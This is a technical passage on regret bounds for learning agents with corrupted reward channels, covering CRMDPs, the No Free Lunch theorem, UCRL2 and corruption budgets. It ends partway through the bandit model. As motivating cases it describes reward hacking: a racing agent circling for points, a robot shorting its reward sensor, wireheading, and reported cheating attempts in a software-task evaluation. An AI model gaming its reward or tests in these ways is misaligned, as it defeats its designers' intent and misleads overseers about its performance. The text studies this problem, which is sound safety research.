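# Regret bounds for learning agents whose reward channel may be corrupted

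## True reward, observed reward and average regret

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A regret bound is a theorem that limits how much reward the agent loses while it learns, compared with an agent that knew its environment from the start. Nearly all regret bounds assume that the agent receives the reward its designers intended. The theory of corrupted reward drops that assumption. The agent receives a signal that may be wrong in places, without being told where, and its designers still judge it by the reward they intended.

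The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the standard set-up, in which time runs in discrete steps. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the mathematical form of this loop. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function that assigns each state a number, here always between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a stationary policy, assigns one action to each state. A learning agent needs a more general policy, because its choices have to depend on what it has seen so far.

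### The corrupt reward MDP

A well-known example of a faulty reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, on which OpenAI trained an agent (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). Most players would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

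The learning algorithm did not malfunction. DeepMind (2020) treats the case as one of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. The points for targets changed which policy was optimal, and the agent found the new optimal policy. Scores can also misrepresent performance in much more recent systems. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust.

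Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turn this gap into a mathematical object. A corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, is an ordinary MDP with one more component:

$$\mu = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot R, \kappa \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the finite sets of states and actions, $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the transition function. The function $\dot R$, with a dot, is the true reward: the reward the designers intend. The new component $\kappa$ is the corruption function. It takes a state and the true reward of that state and returns what the agent receives there, the observed reward, which carries a hat:

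$$\hat R(s) = \kappa_s(\dot R(s))$$

In an uncorrupted state $\kappa_s$ is the identity function, which leaves the reward as it was, so observed and true reward agree. A corrupt state is one where $\kappa_s$ is any other function, so that the observed reward there may differ from the true reward. In the boat race, $\kappa$ does nothing on most of the course and raises the reward in the lagoon. To have numbers to work with, suppose that good racing earns 0.8 per step, both true and observed, while circling has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. (The figures are invented. The shape is that of the real case.)

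The model deliberately does not specify why the two rewards differ, because Everitt and colleagues want a single account of several failures that look quite different. In the boat race, the designers wrote down the wrong reward. A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. In wireheading, an agent hijacks its own reward channel. Another agent learns from a supervisor's behaviour but systematically misreads it. In each case, the observed reward in some states is far from the true reward, and $\kappa$ records only this difference.

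In this model, only the reward is corrupt. The agent always knows which state it is in and can learn the transition function in the usual way. It chooses actions based only on the history of states, actions and observed rewards. It knows which class $\mathcal{M}$ of CRMDPs it may face, but not which member of the class it is in. Any assumption about corruption, such as a limit on the number of corrupt states, is a restriction on $\mathcal{M}$.

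### Why corruption is harder than noise

Most reinforcement learning methods allow for noise in the reward, meaning random errors that are zero on average. The agent can reduce this error by visiting a state repeatedly and averaging the readings. If each reading equals the true reward plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of 10,000 readings has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$. With enough visits, the agent can make the standard error arbitrarily small.

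If the agent visits the lagoon 10,000 times, every observed reward is 1, so the mean is 1, while the true reward is 0. The error is the same after the last visit as after the first. Everitt and colleagues note that the observed reward need not be an unbiased estimate of the true reward, and averaging does not remove bias. If anything, the extra visits leave the agent worse off, because its confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

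Seeking high reward also makes corruption more harmful, because the agent goes where its estimates are high. If a state looked good only because of noise, the agent returns, observes lower rewards and reduces its estimate. When the reward is corrupted, however, returning confirms the inflated value, so the agent is drawn to the states whose reward is most overstated and has no reason to leave.

If observed and true reward never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, an agent that maximises observed reward loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true reward per step compared with the best policy. The best policy's observed reward is at most $\varepsilon$ per step below its true reward, the agent's observed reward is at least as high as that, and the agent's true reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below its observed reward. Everitt and colleagues consider assuming such a bound but set it aside because all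 of their examples violate it. In the lagoon example, the error is as large as the scale of rewards permits.

### Regret

To compare agents one needs a measure of failure. Let $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ be the total true reward that policy $\pi$ collects in environment $\mu$ over $t$ steps, in expectation, since both the environment and the agent may be random. The regret of $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

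Regret is the true reward collected by the best policy that knows the environment, minus the true reward the agent collects. Suppose an agent circles in the lagoon for 100,000 steps and collects no true reward, while a policy that knows the environment races and collects 80,000. The agent's regret is then 80,000, the highest possible. Replacing the dots in the definition with hats would measure regret in observed reward instead. The agent's regret would then be zero, because its 100,000 points of observed reward are the most any policy could have obtained.

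The agent does not know which environment it is in, so a guarantee has to cover all the candidates. Worst-case regret is the largest regret the agent suffers in any member of the class:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi,t) = \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} \mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t)$$

This standard is demanding because an agent that does very well in every environment but one is scored only on that one. It still suits the problem, because nobody reliably knows how likely each kind of corruption is.

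Average regret is regret divided by the number of steps $t$, or $\mathrm{Reg}/t$. The average is over time, not over environments, so "worst-case average regret" means the average regret in the worst environment. Average regret tends to zero exactly when regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $t$.

Consider two agents. The first, the explorer, spends 1,000 steps learning how its environment works, losing 1 per step, and then acts optimally. The second, the settler, immediately settles on a policy that earns 0.3 less per step than the best one.

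| Steps | Explorer, total regret | Explorer, average regret | Settler, total regret | Settler, average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 300 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 30,000 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 300,000 | 0.3 |

At 1,000 steps the settler looks like much the better agent, but the two are level at about 3,300 steps, and the settler falls further behind from then on. Average regret shows this long-run difference clearly. The explorer's average falls towards zero because its loss from learning happened only once, whereas the settler made a permanent mistake and loses 0.3 per step forever. Total regret separates them less clearly because it is positive for both, and even a very good learner's total may grow without limit, as long as it grows slowly enough.

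The other reason to use regret is that it compares the agent's reward with the best achievable reward. Suppose one agent earns 0.6 per step on a course where the best policy earns 0.9, and another earns 0.4 on a harder course where 0.4 is the best possible. The first agent earns more, but it still misses a third of what it could earn, while the second cannot do any better.

### What average regret leaves out

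A finite total loss has no effect on the limit of average regret. If an agent loses 1 at each of its first billion steps and is perfect afterwards, its total regret is a billion, and a billion divided by $t$ still goes to zero as $t$ grows. Proving that average regret tends to zero therefore doesn't establish when the agent will start to perform well, and a designer who cares about that needs the full bound with its constants.

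The scale of rewards adds to the problem, because a single step can add at most 1 to regret. An accident from which the agent recovers in ten steps adds at most about ten, even if it sank the boat. An outcome that designers would regard as a catastrophe may therefore have little effect on total regret, unless they have made its effects on reward last.

The agent also cannot compute its own regret, which is the reward of the best policy minus the reward the agent has earned. In an ordinary MDP, the agent doesn't know the first term, but it can estimate from its data how good the best policy could plausibly be and subtract the reward it has collected, which gives a cautious upper estimate of its regret. With a corrupt reward channel, it doesn't know the second term either, because it may never see the true reward it has earned. The agent in the lagoon, for example, observes nothing that would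 tell it something is wrong. A regret bound for a CRMDP is something a mathematician proves about the agent from outside.

### Traps and diameter

A trap is a state or action after which the agent can no longer reach good long-term reward, even if it recognises the mistake at once. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) formalises this as a state that forces regret to grow at least linearly once the agent has entered it, and gives an example with two actions. The agent begins in a state where it earns 1 each time it chooses action $a$. If it ever chooses $b$, it moves to another state and receives 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that $a$ and $b$ are swapped.

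Suppose an agent doesn't know which of the two environments it is in and chooses $b$ as its first action with probability $p$. In the first environment, it loses nearly all the available reward with probability $p$, so its expected regret is about $pt$ or more. In the second, its expected regret is about $(1-p)t$. For any $p$, at least one of these is $t/2$ or more, so worst-case regret is linear in $t$. The reward signal in this example is perfectly accurate, so traps are a separate difficulty from corruption, and an agent may well face both.

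Kosoy explains that theorists have mostly worked around traps either by assuming there are none or by dividing time into episodes. With episodes, they either reset the agent to its starting state after each one or redefine regret so that each episode takes the agent's situation at its start as given. Under that redefinition, an agent that has fallen into a trap can still have sublinear regret, because regret in every later episode is measured from inside the trap. Kosoy adds that if the class of environments is general enough, algorithms with guarantees of this sort end up entering every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but hardly in surgery or on a spacecraft, which are the kinds of case Kosoy has in mind.

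A similar result holds for asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent's behaviour become optimal in the long run, judged from the situation it is then in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, under a mild assumption on the environment, that asymptotically optimal agents must "try everything" infinitely often. Such an agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it could no longer reach a state of destruction if it tried. Regret as defined above is stricter than either of these measures because it compares the agent with the best policy, which starts at the beginning and never enters the trap.

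The usual way to assume traps away is to require a finite diameter. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second fastest and count its expected number of steps. The diameter is the largest of these numbers:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right]$$

For a boat that moves one section per step along a canal with 50 sections, $D = 49$. If half of its attempts to move fail and leave it where it was, $D = 98$. If the canal has a weir that the boat can go down but not up, $D$ is infinite.

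A finite diameter rules out traps, because the agent can get back from anywhere. An environment without traps can still have an infinite diameter, for example if the agent can't return above the weir but the water below is just as rewarding. Even with a finite diameter, a state might take ten million steps to escape. Such a state is not a trap by the definition, but it is effectively one for an agent that runs for only one million steps.

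### The UCRL2 bound

With a finite diameter and an accurate reward signal, good guarantees exist. The standard one belongs to UCRL2, an algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, built on the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. UCRL2 works in rounds:

1. From all the data so far it estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities for each action in each state, and puts a confidence region around each estimate.
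2. It considers every MDP that fits inside those regions, and picks the one in which an agent could earn the highest average reward.
3. It follows a near-optimal policy for that optimistic MDP until it has taken some action in some state as often during the round as in all earlier rounds together. Then it starts again at step 1.

Optimism helps the agent whether or not the optimistic model is accurate. Regret is small if the policy earns as much reward as the model predicted. If it earns less, the shortfall is evidence against the model, so the confidence regions shrink and the agent will not repeat the mistake many more times.

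For an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret of UCRL2 after $t$ steps is at most

$$34 \, D S \sqrt{A \, t \, \log(t/\delta)}$$

They measure regret against $t$ times the best long-run average reward. This benchmark differs from the one above by an amount of order $D$, which does not grow with $t$ and so makes no difference to the average. If the permitted probability of failure shrinks as $t$ grows, the bound on expected regret is of order $DS\sqrt{At\log t}$.

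Total regret grows roughly as the square root of time, so average regret tends to zero. With a hundred times as many steps, total regret is about ten times as large and average regret about a tenth as large. The bound is proportional to the number of states and to the diameter $D$, but grows only with the square root of the number of actions. It depends on the diameter because the agent has to explore many times, and an exploratory action may take it into a bad region from which it needs up to $D$ steps to return.

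*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* also shows that the square root is unavoidable. For any algorithm, and for all but very small values of $S$, $A$, $D$ and $t$, there is an MDP in which expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAt}$. Ignoring logarithms and constants, UCRL2's upper bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) reports an algorithm that closes this gap up to logarithmic factors.

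Although average regret tends to zero, it may take a very long time before the bound guarantees that it is small. Jaksch and colleagues convert their bound into the number of steps after which average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For a toy problem with 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, their formula gives a little over a trillion steps to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. UCRL2 may do far better on any particular problem, since the formula has to cover the worst one.

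In the boat race, the observed rewards and the transition function form an ordinary MDP with the same diameter as before, so the UCRL2 theorem applies in full to observed reward. Each step outside the lagoon loses at least 0.2 in observed reward, so the agent's average regret in observed reward can vanish only if it spends almost all of its time circling. Its average regret in true reward then rises to 0.8 and stays there. UCRL2's optimism doesn't prevent this, because an optimistic agent corrects its estimates when it observes less reward than it expected, which never happens in the lagoon. If the agent already knew $\dot R$, the bound would hold for true reward as well. Everitt and colleagues use UCRL2 this way, as the second stage of an agent that has first worked out the true reward function. The first stage is the difficult one, and no agent can complete it if $\kappa$ may be any function.

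## Why no agent succeeds without assumptions about the corruption

Suppose an agent can move freely between two states, A and B, and always observes a reward of 1 in both. In one possible environment, the true reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. In another, these values are reversed. One of the two observed rewards is false in each environment, but the agent receives the same signal in both.

Let $f$ be the expected fraction of its time that the agent spends in A. The agent's actions depend only on its observations, which are the same in both environments, so $f$ is the same in both. If A is the good state, the best policy earns 1 per step and the agent earns $f$ on average, so its average regret is $1-f$. If B is the good state, its average regret is $f$. These regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. An agent that chooses between the states by a coin toss at every step has an average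 regret of 1/2 in both environments, and no agent has a better worst case. An agent that always stays in one state has an average regret of 0 in one environment and 1 in the other.

More time doesn't help, because the two regrets add up to 1 however long the agent runs. The agent can reverse its choice at any time, but it never learns whether it should. This differs from Kosoy's example of a trap, where the agent's first action reveals which of the two environments it is in but may be impossible to reverse.

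### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Their theorem takes its name from older "No Free Lunch" theorems about optimisation and learning, which establish that no algorithm beats the others when one averages over all possible problems. It assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class $\mathcal{M}$ contains every true reward function and every corruption function. It assumes nothing about the transition function, which the agent may even know in advance. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every number of steps $t$,

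$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi,t) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\check\pi}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\check\pi,t)$$

The maximum on the right is the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. Every other policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large.

The proof pairs each environment with a twin. Take any environment $\mu$ with true reward function $\dot R$ and corruption function $\kappa$. Its twin $\mu^-$ has the same states, actions and transitions, but

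$$\dot R^-(s) = 1-\dot R(s), \qquad \kappa^-_s(x) = \kappa_s(1-x)$$

The twin's true rewards are the original ones reversed. Its corruption function undoes the reversal and then applies the original corruption, so the observed reward is the same in both:

$$\kappa^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = \kappa_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big) = \kappa_s(\dot R(s)) = \hat R(s)$$

The twin also belongs to the class, because the class contains all functions and the even spacing of rewards ensures that $1-r$ is a possible reward whenever $r$ is.

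In the twin of the boat race, racing has a true reward of 0.2 instead of 0.8, and circling has a true reward of 1 instead of 0. The reading in the lagoon is now correct and the reading on the course is inflated, but every lap looks the same to the agent as in the original race.

Since a policy depends only on states, actions and observed rewards, it produces each history with the same probability in $\mu$ as in $\mu^-$. At every step the true rewards of the two environments add up to 1, so over $t$ steps

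$$\dot G_t(\mu,\pi) + \dot G_t(\mu^-,\pi) = t$$

Write $M$ for the most true reward that any policy can collect in $\mu$, and $m$ for the least. Whichever policy collects the least in $\mu$ collects the most in the twin, namely $t-m$. The regret of $\pi$ in $\mu$ plus its regret in the twin is therefore

$$\big(M-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)\big) + \big(t-m-\dot G_t(\mu^-,\pi)\big) = M-m$$

This sum doesn't depend on $\pi$, so every policy has a total regret of $M-m$ across the twins, and at least half of it is in one of them. The largest regret that any policy can have in $\mu$ is also $M-m$. Choosing $\mu$ to be the environment where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem.

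In the boat race, $M-m$ is 0.8 per step. An agent that always races has an average regret of 0 in the original and 0.8 in the twin, while an agent that always circles has 0.8 in the original and 0 in the twin. An agent that divides its time equally has 0.4 in both.

### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem is weaker than Everitt and colleagues' summary of it, which says that no agent can outperform a random agent without some assumption about the corruption. Suppose that, in the example with states A and B, nine of the ten available actions lead to B. An agent that picks actions at random spends 90 percent of its time in B, so its average regret is 0.9 if A is the good state. An agent that has learned where the actions lead can divide its time equally between the two states, which keeps its average regret to at most 0.5 even if the rewards carry no information.

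The factor of one half often understates how badly the best agent can do. Suppose there are 100 states, the agent can go to any of them at each step, and the observed reward is 1 everywhere. Whatever the agent does, there is some state where it spends at most a hundredth of its time. If that state has a true reward of 1 and all the others have 0, the average regret is at least 0.99. With many states and no assumptions about the corruption, even the best possible agent may do almost as badly as the worst.

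The same obstacle arises with other kinds of incomplete feedback. In partial monitoring, a learner chooses actions and receives feedback that may not reveal its reward. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) classifies such problems with finitely many actions by how fast the unavoidable regret grows. Up to logarithmic factors, this regret is zero or grows as $t^{1/2}$, $t^{2/3}$, or $t$. The paper calls problems with linear regret "hopeless". In these problems, the learner cannot use the feedback to distinguish between two actions that might each be optimal. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives the same linear lower bound for a version in which the rewards need not come from a fixed probability distribution.

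The monitored MDP, in which the agent sometimes receives a blank instead of a reward, is more closely related to this problem. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses "hopeless" for the case where every policy is optimal under some reward function that fits everything the agent can observe, for example because the agent never sees any reward. An agent in a monitored MDP at least knows which rewards it hasn't seen, whereas an agent with a corrupted reward channel can't tell from a reward's value alone whether it is corrupt.

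*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that several reward functions often fit the same data, even if the data are unlimited, and that this ambiguity is harmless as long as they all lead to the same outcome. The twins in the No Free Lunch theorem are the opposite extreme, because the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

### Two assumptions that make the problem easier

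Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because if the corruption function can be anything, observed reward has effectively no connection to true reward. They take the result as a reason to specify the connection, and propose two assumptions.

The assumption of limited reward corruption has two parts. First, the designers have made sure that some states, the safe states, are not corrupt, and the agent knows which ones they are. These might be the states where a robot is back in the laboratory and its makers have checked its sensors. Second, at most $q$ of the remaining states, the risky states, are corrupt, but the agent doesn't know which. The assumption ranges from excluding nothing, when there are no safe states and $q$ equals the total number of states, to excluding corruption altogether, when $q=0$.

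The other assumption is that the environment is easy, which means three things:

- The diameter is finite, so there are no traps.
- In every state the agent has an action that keeps it there.
- High true rewards are common. For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. At least half of them, for example, have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

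The condition on high rewards rules out environments where every state has an observed reward of 0 and the only good state is one whose reading is wrong. No agent could find that state, so we would learn little from its failure. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent can stay in any state, which they acknowledge is usually untrue outside toy problems. But they use this assumption mainly to prove a negative result, which is stronger if it holds even in such a favourable environment.

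### Two agents that fail anyway

Their next theorem concerns two Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior $b$, which gives each environment $\mu$ in the class a probability $b(\mu)$ above zero, and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. The RL agent (for reinforcement learning) maximises the observed reward it expects, and the CR agent (for corrupt reward) maximises the true reward it expects:

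$$\text{RL agent: } \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim b}\big[\hat G_t(\mu,\pi)\big] \qquad\quad \text{CR agent: } \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim b}\big[\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)\big]$$

Here $\hat G_t$ is expected total observed reward, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim b}$ is the average over the environments in the class, weighted by their prior probabilities. Both agents are idealisations that are infeasible to compute in most realistic problems, but practical methods approximate them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, converges to the RL agent's behaviour in simple settings. Everitt and colleagues see cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward function from a person's actions, as an attempt to build a CR agent.

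The difference between the two seems important. To the RL agent, a high reading is the goal. To the CR agent, it is only evidence of high true reward, so the CR agent has no interest in inflating the reading, and it will avoid a state that it believes to be corrupt. One would expect it to do much better. Yet for any number $n$ of risky states, and any limit $q$ from 2 up to $n$, Everitt and colleagues construct a class of easy environments with limited corruption in which both agents do equally badly:

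$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi^{\mathrm{RL}},t) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi^{\mathrm{CR}},t) = 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

The highest average regret possible in an easy environment whose best policy earns 1 per step from the risky states is $1-1/n$. The condition on high rewards implies that every risky state has a true reward of at least $1/n$, so an agent that stays among them loses at most $1-1/n$ per step.

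Take five risky states with observed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. An agent can move between any two states in one step, and at most two states are corrupt. Once it has visited all five, it can learn nothing more, because further visits only repeat the same observed rewards. The RL agent then goes to state 5 and stays there. Suppose states 1 and 5 are corrupt, with true rewards of 1 and 0.2 respectively. The RL agent earns 0.2 per step, while the optimal policy for the true rewards earns 1, so the average regret is 0.8.

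The CR agent chooses according to its prior. If the prior makes corruption unlikely, the agent also goes to state 5 and has the same regret. A prior that gives corruption more weight might lead the agent to treat a perfect score as probably corrupt and prefer state 4. But the class contains another environment with the same readings in which state 4 is the bad choice. The table lists three possible choices and the true rewards that make each one bad.

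| State | Observed reward | True reward if the agent settles in state 5 | True reward if it settles in state 4 | True reward if it settles in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

In each case at most two readings are wrong, high true rewards are common, and the agent earns 0.2 while 1 is available. An agent that distrusts its readings enough to settle in state 1 fails in an environment without corruption. Safe states don't help either, because in the proof they all have the lowest reward, and an agent in a safe state learns nothing about the risky ones.

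The construction needs two corrupt states. If at most one state could be corrupt, the agent could work out that the reading in state 5 is right. The condition on high rewards implies that at least one of the five states has a true reward of 1. If the reading in state 5 were wrong, the other four readings would all be right, and none of them is 1, contradicting this condition. Changing $q$ from 2 to 1 gives the agent no new observations, but it removes from the class the environments that the agent could not otherwise have ruled out.

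For the CR agent, the theorem also has a condition on the prior. In at least one environment of the class, once the agent has seen every state's observed reward, it must expect strictly more true reward in one state than in any other. The proof then constructs an environment with the same observed rewards in which that state has the lowest true reward. Everitt and colleagues include the condition in the theorem itself in the shorter, published version of their paper, and in the longer version they explain that almost all priors satisfy it. The exceptions are some highly uniform priors, which the proof doesn't cover because several states remain tied for the highest expected reward.

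Simple experiments agree with the result for the RL agent. Everitt and colleagues ran Q-learning for a million steps on a small grid with one goal tile, whose true reward was 0.9, and one corrupt tile, whose observed reward was 1 and true reward was 0. Over 100 runs, the agent averaged 0.92 in observed reward and less than 0.01 in true reward. The grid was not an easy environment in the sense of the theorem, because its other tiles had low rewards, but the agent failed in the same way, by settling on the corrupt tile.

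### Whether a good prior would help

Both theorems cover worst cases, and a reader may reasonably object that an agent doesn't need protection against every conceivable corruption function. The older No Free Lunch theorems have drawn the same objection. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls their premise, that any observation is as likely as any other, "misguided" for real situations. The remedy in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) is a prior that gives simple hypotheses more weight than complex ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that these theorems matter in practice only to the extent that real problems fail to match the learner's built-in preferences.

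The objection looks strong for the boat race. In the twin environment, the designers of a racing game wanted the boat to go round in circles, and hardly anyone would give that hypothesis a probability of even 1 percent. An agent that gives it 1 percent and the original environment 99 percent will race, and its expected average regret under that prior is only $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$. The theorems don't contradict this. By definition, the CR agent has the lowest expected regret under its prior, and its worst case may be an environment that is very unlikely under that prior.

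The difficulty is where the 99 percent comes from. By Bayes' rule, the odds between an environment and its twin after any history $h$ are

$$\frac{b(\mu \mid h)}{b(\mu^- \mid h)} = \frac{b(\mu)}{b(\mu^-)} \cdot \frac{P(h \mid \mu)}{P(h \mid \mu^-)} = \frac{b(\mu)}{b(\mu^-)}$$

because both environments give every history the same probability. If the odds were 99 to 1 at the start, they are still 99 to 1 after a million laps. Had the designers entered them the wrong way round, the agent would circle forever and be just as confident. In ordinary learning problems, a poor prior matters less and less as data come in, which is a large part of why people are relaxed about choosing one. Here it matters as much at the end as at the beginning.

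Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) divides a model's unknowns into those the data bear on directly and those they don't. Given the values of the first kind, no data can change the probabilities of the second. But if the prior links the two kinds, data about the first can carry information about the second. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, likewise show that a prior can sometimes identify a quantity that the data alone cannot.

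In the five-state example with $q=1$, the readings established the true reward of state 5 only because the limit on corruption had already excluded the alternatives. If that limit does not hold, the agent draws the wrong conclusion and no later reading will correct it.

A simplicity prior, which favours environments with shorter descriptions, requires no knowledge of boats. But it can favour an environment over its twin, or the twin over the original, only by a limited factor, because the twin's description is the original description plus an instruction to subtract from 1 in two places. Worse, the simplest account of any set of readings is usually that none of them is corrupt, so an agent with a strong preference for simplicity would conclude that the lagoon is the best place on the course.

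Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyse a closely related problem. Their agent observes a person's behaviour perfectly and tries to infer what the person wants. It has to infer both a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If the reversed planner $-p$ is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then $-p$ applied to $-R$ produces the same behaviour as $p$ applied to $R$, so a person who competently pursues a goal acts just like a person who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong.

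The two explanations are about equally complex, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann also find useless explanations that are about as simple as any can be, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. They argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than these. Their result depends on the language used to measure complexity, since one could always contrive a language that makes the right answer short. They restrict it to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a function.

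People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that are "not learned from observations". They find this encouraging because a fairly small set of such assumptions might be enough for a machine too.

Corruption can affect the state the agent prefers even though nature is not an adversary. If two of 1,000 states were corrupt at random, the chance of the truly best state being one of them would be 0.2 percent. But the agent chooses its favourite after the corruption happens, by looking for high observed rewards, so a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 will be among its top candidates wherever it is. Everitt and colleagues observe that in their motivating examples, including the lagoon and the shower, the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers.

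The objection does show that the theorems poorly predict how an agent will perform, since an agent with a sensible prior may do well in most environments it meets. But whoever supplies the prior makes an assumption about the corruption, as the No Free Lunch theorem requires, and the agent cannot use its rewards to test that assumption.

### Telling the twins apart, or hedging

To do better, an agent needs information that differs between the twins. It might learn a state's reward from somewhere else, or ask someone who knows the true reward. An assumption can also remove one of the twins from the class, as limiting corruption to one state did above.

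Even under a strict limit on corruption, some environments may be impossible to tell apart from their observed rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers an adversary who replaces each reward reading with probability $\varepsilon$. It constructs two MDPs, each with one state and one action, whose observed rewards follow the same distribution although their true values differ by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Any estimate of the value must therefore be off by at least that order in one of them. When $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the two values are closer together, so confusing the MDPs causes a smaller error.

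An agent that can't tell the twins apart can hedge, as the coin-tossing agent did when it accepted an average regret of 1/2 to avoid the risk of 1. It can also hedge by being cautious. For monitored MDPs, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has the agent treat every reward it can never observe as the lowest possible one and then choose the best policy. This works because the agent knows which rewards are missing. If any state may be corrupt, the same rule gives every state the lowest reward, and no policy looks better than another. If some states were known to be safe, the rule would keep the agent in them, but in the second theorem's environments those states give the lowest possible reward. Hedging leads to much less regret if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but the agent has to be told that they do.

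## Exploration when the total amount of corruption is limited

Another way to restrict corruption is to limit its total over the whole run. An adversary may alter any reward at any time, but the alterations may not total more than a corruption budget $C$. This excludes the reversed environments of the No Free Lunch theorem, because reversing the rewards uses up some of the budget at every step. If an agent keeps trying its options for long enough, the true rewards must therefore outweigh the false ones. The remaining questions are how long that takes and how much reward the agent loses in the meantime.

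### The budget model

The first results concerned the multi-armed bandit, a learning problem with a single state and $K$ actions, called options here. Each option gives a random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed mean that the agent doesn't know. An option's gap is the difference between the highest mean and its own. Regret is the sum of the gaps of the options the agent chooses over $t$ rounds, and without corruption a good algorithm keeps it on the order of $\log t$.

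Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, added an adversary to this problem. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent assigns a probability to each option.
2. The environment draws a true reward $\dot r(a)$ for each option $a$.
3. The adversary, who knows the probabilities, the true rewards and everything that happened earlier, replaces the true rewards with observed rewards $\hat r(a)$ between 0 and 1.
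4. The agent draws an option and receives its observed reward.

The corruption in a round is the largest change to any option's reward, and the budget limits the sum over all rounds:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\max_a \big|\hat r_s(a)-\dot r_s(a)\big| \;\le\; C$$

With one unit of budget, the adversary can turn a single reward of 1 into a 0, or shift ten rewards by 0.1 each.

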